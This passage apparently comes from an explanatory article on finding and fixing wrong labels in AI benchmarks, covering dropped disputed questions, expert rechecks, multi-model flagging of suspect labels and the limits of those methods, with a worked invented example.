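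**Dropping questions that experts disagree on** can remove a lot of training material. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, in *HLE-Verified*. They passed 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and set aside 689 as uncertain, partly because experts disagreed or the answer rested on unstated assumptions. Leaving such questions out of training avoids rewarding a model for defending one side of an open question, but it also removes practice on the disputes where users most need the model to respond well.

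Ye and colleagues also set aside 160 test cases because their five agents could not agree. The researchers warn that all five agents used the same model and instructions, so voting would not correct a shared misreading of a scoring rule.

**Rechecking disputed answers** is the only one of the four that replaces a wrong label with a right one. In the invented example, experts would review 64 answers instead of 1,000 and could correct 24 of the 30 labels that reward shared errors. If the reviewers were right 90 percent of the time, about 6 of the 64 labels would be wrong, down from 24. The reviewers should not be the people who raised the objections. If those people always upheld their own view, they would fix 24 labels but make 40 correct ones wrong. Ye and colleagues reduced this bias by having physicians work out most of the scores without seeing either label.

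Models can help find suspect labels before anyone disputes them. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. Stronger models match the label of a hard question more often than weaker models do if the label is right, but they match wrong labels less often. Land and Bikel fitted both patterns to each question and ranked the questions by how much better the wrong-label pattern fit. Of the top 200, 95 percent had wrong labels, according to a strong model that weighed several other models' judgments. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) used a simpler version for medical exams, looking for questions on which none of their 12 models matched the label and at least eight chose the same alternative.

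These methods work only when models disagree with the label. If every model makes the label's mistake, the question looks easy and correctly labeled. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions from their main analysis because every generative model had given the same answer, and most of those answers matched the label. *KisMATH* has the same limitation because its search began with problems where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the label. Models are therefore good at finding copying errors they didn't make themselves, but they often miss errors that come from a shared misconception.

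Objections from experts can catch some of those misconceptions, but they don't show how many remain. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrected a benchmark by rechecking questions where a confident system's answers had been marked wrong, notes that the overall error rate is still unknown and that only a random audit would establish it. In the invented example, 6 shared errors remain among the 766 matching answers that nobody disputed. A random check of 100 of those answers would find at least one of the errors only a little more than half the time.
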